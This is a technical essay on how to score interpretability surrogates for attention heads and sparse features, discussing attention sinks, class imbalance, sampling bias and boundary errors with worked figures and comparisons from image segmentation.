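In GPT-2 small, one of the models that Hayes and colleagues tested, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention goes to the first token, and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis because it was uninformative. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports 56% for the same model on prose, mathematics and code, excluding the early layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports 52% for the larger GPT-2 Medium.

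Newer models have sinks too. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B give the first token an average weight above 0.3. That threshold is low, since a program that attends only to the first token would score just 0.18 on a head that barely passes it. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text.

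The first token's content has little to do with how much attention it receives. When Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the identity of GPT-2's first token, its share of attention stayed at 56%. When they replaced its position signal with the second token's, the share fell to 2%. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random strings of tokens, and 91% of its heads still passed the threshold.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so weight placed there has little effect on the head's output. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a replacement for softmax that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

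### What a first-token baseline would score

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline. A program that always attends to the first token misplaces exactly the attention that the head sends elsewhere. If the head's average weight on the first token is m, then T = 1 − m, and

soft IoU of the first-token program = m / (2 − m)

This program scores 0.94 on a head that puts 97% of its attention on the first token. Its average score over all GPT-2 heads depends on how the 57% of attention on the first token is distributed across them. If every head had exactly that share, the average would be 0.40. If 57% of the heads put all their attention on the first token and the rest put none there, it would be 0.57. Any other distribution would give an average between these two.

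So the programs probably do beat this baseline on GPT-2, with a mean of 0.69 (or 0.61 by the appendix table), but a program that ignores the words could still get a good part of that score. The baseline estimate is rough, because Vig and Belinkov used sentences from Wikipedia, and the baseline would score higher on shorter ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so every valid program gets the first row right, and the next few rows have few tokens to choose from. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore measure sinks only in the second half of each text.

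The question is more open for individual heads. Hayes and colleagues say that programs attending mainly to the first token approximate a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, and they suspect that the highest-scoring heads are largely sinks. They also caution that such programs can differ on other tokens. In their chart of program types, first-token programs dominate the early layers. This is odd because Vig and Belinkov found that heads in those layers pay little attention to the first token. One possible reason is that Hayes and colleagues grouped the programs by their written descriptions, which may not accurately reflect what the programs do. Another is that a first-token program can be the best available for a head and still fit badly, and the early layers were generally harder to fit.

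The missing baseline also makes it hard to interpret the rise from 69% to 79% with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialized and so easier to write as programs. But stronger sinks would also raise the scores, even if the programs explained the heads no better. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks get stronger with size within the Llama 3.1 family, but Gu and colleagues saw such a trend in only one of the five families they compared. The three models scored here also come from different families, so size may not be the cause at all.

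Sinks might also help explain the poor fit for BERT, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to the model reading in both directions. No single default would fit all of BERT's heads because, according to Su and colleagues, the early heads favour a marker at the start of the text, the middle heads a marker that separates sentences, and the deep heads full stops and similar tokens.

Running the first-token program on the same heads and sentences could settle all of this with little effort, since writing it doesn't require a language model. Its scores would give a baseline for every head. If a program scores 0.82 on a head where the baseline also scores 0.82, the score is no evidence that it captures anything beyond the sink, but the same score would be impressive on a head where the baseline scores 0.10.

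### Whether sink heads matter

One could reply that a first-token program is a good description of a head that does nothing, and there is evidence for this. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models and tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a strong sink hardly changed the results. When they pruned the heads with the strongest sinks together, at a ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641.

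More aggressive pruning, at 25%, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 0.673 to 0.631 and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.7 to 20.6. So at least some of these heads affect the model's output on some inputs.

Attention weights are also an imperfect way to find inactive heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding them in 14 models. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads, with a different set for each input, and keep MMLU accuracy within one percentage point. For most models, the size of a head's output identified inactive heads best. Relying on first-token attention alone would have missed more than 7% of them.

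A head can also perform its function on only a few tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise defaults to the opening marker. Suppose the head switches completely between the two, and a 40-token text contains one apostrophe. A program that always attends to the first token is then wrong in one row out of 40, so T is 0.025 and soft IoU is 0.95. On text with no apostrophes, soft IoU is 1. An auditor could not learn the head's function from either score.

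Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that the default is useful in itself. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model too much mixing would make the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty token adds almost nothing to this mixing. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This supports the argument, although removing the marker also gives the model input of a kind it rarely saw in training, which could disturb it in other ways. The sink as a whole can be important even if the model can spare any one sink head.

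If sinks are useful to the model, soft IoU is right to reward a program for reproducing them. That would also count against the third program for the invented head. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head outputs 0.1 times the value vector of "Lily", while the third program outputs 0.3 times that vector. The program's output has the right direction but is three times too large, so it is further from the head's output than the zero vector produced by the program that attends only to the first token. Although the third program better describes what the head responds to, it could well be a worse replacement for the head in the model.

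Deleting the first column makes sense only if the first token contributes little to the head's output, which the attention table can't show. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models that look the same in the table. In one, the sink's value vector is less than a fifth of the usual size, and setting it to zero changes little. In the other, the vector has a normal size and the head copies the same information from it to many tokens, so removing it changes the model's representations. It is less clear whether language models have the second kind to the same extent, but the size of the first token's value vector is easy to check. If it is small, an auditor can learn more about the head's particular job by scoring without the first column; otherwise, the column is part of that job and should stay in the score.

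## Components that are rarely active: class imbalance and sampling

Unlike an attention head, which assigns weight at every token, a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder is zero on almost all tokens, because researchers train the autoencoder to keep most features inactive at any one time. Statisticians call this uneven split between active and inactive cases *class imbalance*. It can make a poor surrogate look nearly perfect, depending on how the score is calculated and which inputs are used.

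### A thousand tokens in a million

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a test corpus. A surrogate predicts all 1,000 activations but also predicts activity on 1,000 other tokens, so half of its positive predictions are wrong. The table compares this broad surrogate with a narrow one, which finds half of the activations and makes no false positives, and an empty one, which never predicts activity.

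Three of the scores are new. *Accuracy* is the share of all cells on which the surrogate is right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of inactive cells that the surrogate correctly leaves inactive. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

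| Surrogate | TP | FP | FN | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | IoU | F1 (Dice) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| broad | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| narrow | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The broad and empty surrogates have the same accuracy because each makes 1,000 mistakes in a million tokens. Balanced accuracy penalizes the empty surrogate but barely penalizes the broad one's false positives, since it divides them by the 999,000 inactive tokens. IoU and F1 don't use true negatives, so correctly classified inactive tokens can't dilute the errors. MCC includes true negatives, but they nearly cancel out of the formula when almost every token is one. MCC is then close to the square root of precision times recall, which for the broad surrogate is √0.5, or about 0.71.

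Reinke and colleagues give an example from image analysis in which accuracy is 0.95 and balanced accuracy is 0.85, but MCC is only 0.05. These values can occur together only if about one case in 4,000 is positive. A false-positive rate of 5% then produces about 200 false alarms for every actual positive. For the same reason, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a detector's usefulness.

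### Deleting labels and adding labels

Interpretability researchers have used all of these scores and many others, often without explaining why they chose them. Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 metrics and ran two tests on each. Both tests start from the best available label for a neuron, recorded as a list of the inputs the label applies to.

- The *missing-labels test* deletes each positive entry in the list with probability one half. The result imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
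- The *extra-labels test* adds positive entries on random inputs until the list is about twice as long. The result imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on average. A metric passed if this happened for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for two sets of neurons. One set came from real image and language models. The other was simulated, with neurons that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

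Five metrics passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two were borderline and the other eleven failed. The table gives the share of real neurons on which selected metrics detected the change. Its last column comes from a different experiment, described below.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
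| F1 (Dice) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| precision-recall area | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| ROC area | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
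| rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

Recall can't fall when a label gets broader, so it scores zero on the extra-labels test. Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision drops for only about half of the neurons, by chance.

Most of the other failures come from imbalance. For a simulated neuron with prevalence p, the extra-labels test lowers accuracy by exactly p and balanced accuracy by about p/2, so both drops approach zero as the neuron gets rarer. IoU drops by 0.5 at any prevalence. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, where the test amounts to the broad surrogate above, accuracy drops by 0.001 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005.

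The mean activation difference is a neuron's average activation where the label applies minus its average where the label doesn't. Deleting half of the labels leaves the first average unchanged. It also barely changes the second, because the activations that lost their labels are averaged with a huge number of zeros.

IoU passes with 93.6%, but it did not detect the missing labels for about one real neuron in sixteen. This can happen when a label is already far too broad. For example, a label with 1,000 true positives, 99,000 false positives and no false negatives has an IoU of 0.0100. Deleting half of its entries halves the true positives and nearly halves the union, so IoU only falls to 0.0099.

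The choice of 0.001 as the cut-off affects some results. On the final layer of one image model, accuracy detected the missing labels for none of the neurons at 0.001 but for 66% of them at 0.0001. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the better criterion is whether the drop in score stays above some fixed size however rarely the neuron is active. F1 meets this criterion with any cut-off below one third, while accuracy can't meet it with any cut-off. The overall pattern held when they varied the proportions of labels deleted and added, and when they replaced the random additions with real superclasses from a dictionary of concepts. Balanced accuracy did better with the real superclasses (65% instead of 0% in one comparison) but still didn't reach the pass mark.

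Oikarinen and colleagues describe both tests as necessary conditions, so a metric that passes may still be a bad one. The tests check only whether a score moves in the right direction after a large change to the label, so a score could pass both and still barely react to a missed trigger. The experiments covered only components with a single value per input and left out attention heads, so IoU passing the tests doesn't show that soft IoU would pass on attention tables.

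### Neurons whose function is known

The last column of the table shows how well each metric identifies the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known in advance, mainly those in the final layer of a classifier, where training assigns each neuron to one class. They scored every neuron against every label in a list and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A value of 1 means every correct pair ranked above every incorrect one, and random guessing gives about 0.

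Correlation did best at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and then IoU and F1 at 0.814. Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU and F1 did worst because they first reduce activations to zeros and ones. This discards information about activation strength, and no single threshold suits every neuron.

IoU scored barely higher than precision (0.804), which fails the missing-labels test badly. Most wrong labels in a list of classes are probably unrelated to the neuron, and even a one-sided metric can reject those. Auditors usually face labels that are slightly too narrow or too broad, which are harder to reject. Oikarinen and colleagues also caution that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, so the ranking shouldn't carry too much weight.

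Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on cosine similarity, although it passed both tests and came second here. It divides the sum of the products of activation and prediction by the product of the two vectors' norms, without first subtracting their averages. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of neurons in a bird classifier, a change that the next layer of a network could cancel. The known-concept score for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table, and the drop is even larger in their text. A neuron with a constant added is never inactive, so it looks most similar to concepts that are nearly always present. Correlation is cosine similarity with the averages subtracted, so its score did not change.

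### When a few activations decide the correlation

A few very strong activations can outweigh all the others in a correlation, because correlation uses squared deviations. These experiments don't show this weakness. Suppose the feature with 1,000 active tokens has a value of 20 on 50 of them and 1 on the remaining 950. A surrogate that predicts only the 50 strong activations, at the right strength, has a correlation of 0.98 with the feature, although it misses 95% of the active tokens. If every value above zero counts as active, its IoU is 0.05.

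In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found the same kind of problem in another score based on squares. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance in a layer's activity it reconstructs. In the middle layers of the language models they examined, 70–99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction because of a few enormous activations, which models use to create attention sinks. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1 / (1 − w). For Qwen, that factor was roughly 890.

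Delisle and Tan measured how well autoencoders rebuild a whole layer, and the correlation for a single feature may be distorted to a different degree, depending on how uneven that feature's activations are. Giving strong activations more weight can be justified, since they probably affect the model more, but an auditor should know when they dominate the correlation. Recomputing it without the strongest 5% of activations would show this. In the example above, removing them would leave the surrogate with nothing to predict.

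### Is the precision-recall area better for rare components?

Some surrogates give a graded prediction, such as a judge's confidence that a label applies. Computing IoU from these predictions requires choosing a cut-off. Two popular scores avoid that choice by covering all cut-offs.

The *ROC area* (receiver operating characteristic area, or AUROC) is the probability that a random active token gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one. The *precision-recall area* (AUPRC) is the average precision as lowering the cut-off raises recall from 0 to 1. Random guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5 at any prevalence, but a precision-recall area equal to the prevalence.

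Textbooks and papers commonly recommend the precision-recall area for imbalanced data, and the results of Oikarinen and colleagues seem to agree, since it passed both tests and the ROC area failed one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general recommendation is wrong. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

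- ROC area = 1 − average of F(t)
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of F(t) / S(t)

Both averages are over the active tokens, where t is the surrogate's prediction for each token. F(t) is the share of inactive tokens with a prediction above t, and S(t) is the share of all tokens with a prediction above t. The only difference that depends on the surrogate is the division by S(t). S(t) is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there greatly reduces the area under the precision-recall curve.

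A second theorem considers swapping an inactive token with the active token ranked just below it. The swap raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever it happens in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more the higher up it happens. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric depends on which mistakes matter, not on imbalance. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives do more harm, as in picking a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend the ROC area when misses do more harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows yet how harmful each mistake is. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better under imbalance, and 167 of those cited nothing in support.

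They also prove that, under certain conditions, the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, they repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area. The group with more positives gained most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the other group's ROC area fell. On real data, the results were mixed when positives were about equally common in the groups. If this bias carries over to components, a search guided by the precision-recall area would refine the surrogate on text where the component is often active, such as code, and neglect text where it is rarely active.

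Two other papers from 2024 take a similar position. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues that class imbalance should not be confused with the cost of errors. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated classifiers of fixed skill on data with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. The ROC area stayed constant, but the precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the guessing baseline or dividing by it did not remove the shift, because its size depends on the classifier.

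There are still reasons to use the precision-recall area. In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) compared how well it and the ROC area separate classifiers of similar quality once sampling noise is taken into account. The ROC area was usually better, but the precision-recall area was better among high-quality classifiers for rare outcomes, a category that fits good surrogates for sparse features. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects its models by average precision, which is closely related to the precision-recall area, and also reports the ROC area.

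Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, show how the ROC area can mislead when it is reported alone. Their model predicted which of 17,018 COVID-19 patients would need dialysis, and 9.5% of them did. Its ROC area was 0.928, but at the usual cut-off its precision was 0.539 and its recall 0.372, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.28.

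McDermott and colleagues would reply that a high value is harmless if the score still ranks models correctly. ROC area does so in the worked example, where the broad surrogate scores 0.9995 and the perfect surrogate scores 1. It fails the extra-labels test only because that gap is below 0.001. This is a good defence when comparing surrogates, but an auditor usually has only one and must decide whether it is good enough. Few people would guess from 0.9995 that half of the broad surrogate's predicted activations are wrong, whereas its precision-recall area of 0.5 shows the problem clearly.

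### The same surrogate on a different mix of inputs

IoU shares the precision-recall area's dependence on prevalence. If a surrogate has recall R and wrongly predicts activity on a share F of the inactive tokens, then at prevalence p

IoU = pR / (p + (1 − p)F)

The broad surrogate has R = 1 and F = 0.001. Its IoU is 0.50 when the feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, 0.91 when it is active on 1%, and 0.999 when it is active on half of them, even though the surrogate is the same in all three cases. A higher IoU for one feature than for another may therefore only mean that the first feature is more common, and anyone can raise an IoU by testing on text where the feature is active more often.

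It costs too much to have a person or a large model judge an English label on a million tokens for every feature, so several projects that label neurons and features in language models use *top-and-random sampling*, in which half of the test inputs come from the component's strongest activations and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 inputs of each kind. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real neurons with uniform sampling, but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling. They think this explains why an earlier study found low F1 scores for labels that had scored very well on top-and-random correlation.

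In the worked example, a test on 25 of the active tokens and 25 random ones has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the broad surrogate's 1,000 false positives. Otherwise the surrogate looks perfect, because it gets all the active tokens right. A surrogate with 27,000 false positives, which is wrong in 96% of its positive predictions, would still look perfect about half of the time. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the broad surrogate's false positives would require about 3,000 random tokens.

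Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling strong activations is acceptable if one corrects for it afterwards. The usual correction weights each sampled token by the number of tokens it represents, so each of the 25 active tokens counts as 40 and each of 25 random inactive tokens counts as 39,960. This makes the estimated number of false positives right on average, but any single estimate is useless. The estimated IoU is 1 if the sample contains no false positives and 1,000 / (1,000 + 39,960), or 0.02, if it contains one, so no sample can give the true value of 0.50.

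### Looking for false positives where they are likely

Sampling from the surrogate's own predictions is far more efficient. The broad surrogate predicts activity on 2,000 tokens, and about 25 of a random 50 of these predictions will be wrong, which gives an estimate of precision. A second sample of 50 tokens on which the component is active gives an estimate of recall, and IoU can be calculated from the two estimates. These 100 tokens reveal an error that 25 random tokens would almost always miss. Finding the surrogate's positive predictions is easy if it is a program or formula, because a computer can run it on the whole corpus. If it is an English label, a cheap model can make a rough first pass to find inputs where the label may apply, and a better judge can check a sample of them. The judge should also check some of the inputs that the cheap model rejected, because any it rejected wrongly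 would otherwise count as true negatives.

Testers can also collect *hard negatives*, inputs that nearly fit the description but don't activate the component. Random text rarely contains any. For a feature labelled "the number 54", useful ones would include 53, 45 and "fifty-four". They show where a description stops being true, and a few dozen can be enough to refute it. But a score on hard negatives doesn't estimate precision on ordinary text, because the tester chose them for being difficult. Testers should report this score separately and explain how they found or wrote the inputs.

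To measure precision, a tester can also have a generative model create new inputs from the label and check whether the component activates on them. But if researchers compare those inputs with an ordinary data set and treat everything in it as lacking the concept, the data may have missing labels. For example, if the label is "dog", any ordinary pictures that show dogs will be marked incorrectly. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that such studies tend to use metrics that fail the missing-labels test, since missing labels have little effect on those metrics' scores. They suggest combining precision from generated inputs with recall from real ones. The resulting F1 would pass their tests, but its precision would depend on how many of the generated inputs fit the label, which may have little to do with how often such inputs occur in practice.

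Human raters also make errors, and these matter more when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept applies to 1 input in 1,000 and a rater gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Among a million inputs, the rater says yes to 950 that fit the concept and to about 50,000 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the yes answers are correct. Taking the majority answer of three independent raters raises that share to only about 12%.

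One remedy is to send raters mostly inputs that are likely to be informative, then correct for the uneven sampling. Another is to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to apply. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, one yes from this rater raises the probability to only 2%, but three independent yeses raise it to 87%. Raters who share a misconception are not independent. A model that is inexpensive to run can supply a different prior for each input, so that one yes is enough for an obvious dog but not for a blurred shape. The ratings then partly reflect that model's estimates. A report that uses this method should therefore show how much the scores change with a different prior.

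### What IoU still leaves open

IoU handles imbalance better than most alternatives, but it doesn't show whether a surrogate flags too many tokens or too few. The broad and narrow surrogates both score 0.50, and F1 and MCC don't separate them either. Someone using the broad surrogate as an alarm would have to check 2,000 flagged tokens in a million to find the 1,000 real activations, which is tolerable. The narrow surrogate would miss 500 of those activations.

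IoU also doesn't show how few activations were used to calculate it. A test set of 10,000 tokens contains only about ten activations of a feature with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a set of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. Suppose a surrogate finds eight of ten activations and makes two false predictions. Its IoU is 8/12, or 0.67, and one more miss would lower this to 0.58. A surrogate that finds 800 of 1,000 activations and makes 200 false predictions has the same IoU, but one more miss would lower it by less than 0.001. Scores that cover every cut-off don't solve this problem because, as Beam notes, the precision-recall curve is itself imprecise in small, strongly imbalanced samples. As with the recall of a rare trigger, a report should give the number of activations next to the score, preferably with a confidence interval. Adding inactive tokens can reveal more false positives,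 but a reliable estimate of recall requires more activations.

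## Boundary errors: where activation starts, and on which token

Two surrogates with identical counts can make their mistakes in different places. One may start every activation a token too early, while the other predicts activity in the middle of an unrelated paragraph. IoU depends only on the counts, so it can't distinguish them. Pang and Zhao showed this by moving blocks of correct and incorrect pixels around a large square without changing how many there were. IoU was 0.275 for all four arrangements, but repairing the mask would take an estimated 10 edits for two of them and 13 for the other two.

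A component's activity has position boundaries, which are the pixels or tokens where a run of activity begins or ends. It also has a strength boundary, which is the value above which an activation counts as activity. Segmentation research has mostly dealt with position boundaries.

### Large objects and thin ones

Suppose a predicted square extends one pixel too far on every side. If the real square is 10 pixels wide, IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. If it is 100 pixels wide, IoU is 10,000/10,404, or 0.96, even though the outline is still off by one pixel. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) explains that an object's interior grows with the square of its width, but its outline grows only in proportion to its width. In a large object, the correct interior pixels therefore far outnumber the errors at the edge.

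People outline large objects no less exactly than small ones, so this isn't reasonable. Cheng and colleagues cite a classic study in which two people's outlines of the same object seldom differed by more than 1% of the image diagonal, whatever the object's size. In their example, two annotators outlined a fridge and a wing with similar discrepancies at the edges. The outlines of the fridge, which is over 100 times larger than the wing, had an IoU of 0.97, and those of the wing had an IoU of 0.81.

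Thin objects have the opposite problem. Pang and Zhao shifted a strip three pixels wide sideways. The table compares IoU with the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest displacement between two outlines.

| Shift in pixels | IoU | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

Once the strip has moved by its own width, IoU can't fall any further, so it no longer matters how far away the prediction is. (Soft IoU ignores the distance of misplaced attention in the same way.)

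### Scores for the outline

Cheng and colleagues propose *Boundary IoU*, which takes three steps:

1. Trace the contour of each mask.
2. In each mask, keep only the pixels within a distance d of its own contour, which leaves a rim.
3. Compute ordinary IoU between the two rims.

They set d to 2% of the image diagonal, about 15 pixels, because at that width the median score between two expert annotators was above 0.9. With this setting, the fridge scores 0.87 instead of 0.97, and the wing still scores 0.81. The change is much larger for Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model known for its blobby outlines. Its average precision on large objects, a summary score built on IoU, was 66.0 with ordinary IoU but 25.9 with the boundary version. On small objects the two scores were almost equal (44.9 and 44.8), because nearly all of a small object lies within d of its edge.

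Boundary IoU misses errors deep inside an object. A disc and a ring with the same outer edge get a perfect score if the ring is exactly d pixels wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lower of Boundary IoU and ordinary IoU.

*Normalized surface distance*, also known as surface Dice, starts from a tolerance. It is the share of the two outlines, taken together, that lies within the tolerance of the other outline:

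(reference outline near the predicted one + predicted outline near the reference one) / total length of both outlines

An error within the tolerance doesn't lower this score, and beyond the tolerance an error of two millimetres lowers it as much as one of fifty. Missing a small object entirely lowers the score only by that object's share of the total outline, so the score can stay high despite the miss, much as IoU can.

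The *95th-percentile Hausdorff distance* (HD95) measures how far apart the outlines are:

1. For every point on the predicted outline, find the distance to the nearest point on the reference outline.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances.
3. Repeat both steps from the reference outline to the predicted one.
4. Report the larger of the two percentiles.

The plain Hausdorff distance uses the maximum instead of the percentile, and the average surface distance uses the mean. Measuring in both directions is important. In Pang and Zhao's test with a missing small square, the average distance from the predicted outline to the reference was 0, because everything the prediction contained was in the right place, but the average distance from the reference to the predicted outline was 9.3 pixels. HD95 was 66 pixels, which clearly showed the omission even though IoU had barely dropped.

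But HD95 misses any error that affects less than 5% of each outline. A single stray pixel gave a Hausdorff distance of 64 and an HD95 of 0. The percentile is meant to exclude such pixels because they are usually noise, but it could also exclude a rare trigger.

### One name, several programs

Distance scores also depend on the software. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, compared 11 open-source tools. Two measure distances from every pixel in the mask instead of only those on the outline, which adds many zeros where the masks overlap. Of the eight tools that offer HD95, four take the larger of the two percentiles, three pool all the distances before taking one percentile, and one averages the two percentiles. On the same pair of masks, their results could differ by more than 100 mm.

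In Pang and Zhao's experiments, pooling alone lowered the average HD95 for a stray patch of 5 by 5 pixels from 63.7 pixels under the larger-of-two rule to 15.9 pixels, because the correct points on the reference outline diluted the error.

The tools also handle empty masks differently. When only one of the two masks was empty, most returned an infinite value, an error or "not a number", but one returned a Hausdorff distance of 0, the best possible score. This matters a great deal for a rarely active component, whose reference is empty on most inputs. Podobnik and Vrtovec recommend handling empty masks outside the tool and naming the tool and its version. Dice, and presumably IoU, is easier to reproduce. On pairs of non-empty real masks, all the tools gave the same Dice score apart from rounding. But overlap scores need a rule for empty masks too. When both masks were empty, six tools gave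 a Dice score of 1, one gave 0 and the rest gave no usable value. In one of Pang and Zhao's tests, a fifth of the reference masks were empty. The average IoU of one type of prediction was 0.70 with empty pairs counted as 0, 0.90 with them counted as 1, and 0.875 without them. Two laboratories should therefore agree on this rule before they compare IoUs.

### Off by one token

Text has only one dimension, so the outline of an event is just its first and last token. If a surrogate predicts a run of the right length L but shifts it by d tokens, the two runs share L − d tokens and together cover L + d. For d up to L, therefore,

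IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

For larger shifts it is 0. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faint bands in electron diffraction patterns, gives the same formula for long strips. The table shows the result for a shift of one token, and for surrogates that start the run one token early or late but end it correctly.

| Length of run | Shifted by one | Starts one early | Starts one late |
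|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.95 |

Long runs can keep IoU high even when a surrogate gets short runs wrong. The invented feature from earlier is active on 1,900 tokens of code in 20 long runs, 75 single-token years, and 25 tokens in five log requests. A surrogate that is one token late on everything shares 1,900 tokens with the feature out of a union of 2,100, so its IoU is 0.905 even though it misses all 75 years.

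Boundary IoU would correct ordinary IoU's leniency towards long runs. With rims three tokens wide at each end, a 20-token run shifted by one scores 0.5, the same as a three-token run. It doesn't help with single tokens, which are all rim and still score 0 when shifted by one. It also has a version of the disc-and-ring problem. A surrogate that marks only the first three and last three tokens of a 20-token quotation gets a perfect Boundary IoU, but its ordinary IoU is 0.3.

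### Should a near miss count?

A common remedy for thin targets is to allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of one token, a predicted token counts as correct if the component is active on it or on a direct neighbour. An active token counts as found if the surrogate predicts activity on it or on a direct neighbour. Precision and recall are then computed from these counts as usual. A surrogate that is always one token late gets perfect precision and recall, even when each activation lasts only one token.

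In image segmentation, the main argument for a tolerance is that the reference is uncertain. Weng and colleagues had two people experienced with these diffraction patterns independently mark the faint bands in 15 images, and the two sets of masks had an IoU of only 0.55. The original annotations had an IoU of 0.40 and 0.41 with the two new sets, largely because the new regions covered about twice the area. The model scored between 0.39 and 0.42 against the new sets, so by that measure it did about as well as the original human annotator.

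This argument is weaker for components. The reference is a recording, so it shows exactly which token had which activation. Only some surrogates leave the position uncertain. If the label is "New York", a judge may mark both words, while a model that processes text from left to right can't recognise the name until the second. If the component activates only on "York", the IoU is 0.5 because of a convention about marking names. A program specifies exact tokens, so its boundary errors can't be explained this way.

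Neighbouring tokens can also have very different meanings. Suppose a feature activates on "not" in "do not delete the log", but the surrogate predicts activity on "delete". A one-token tolerance counts this as a match, even though the feature tracks negation and the surrogate tracks deletion. The tolerance hides the error only where the two words are adjacent. The surrogate would produce a false positive on "please delete the log", so the evaluation can still reveal the error if the test text contains enough sentences of that kind.

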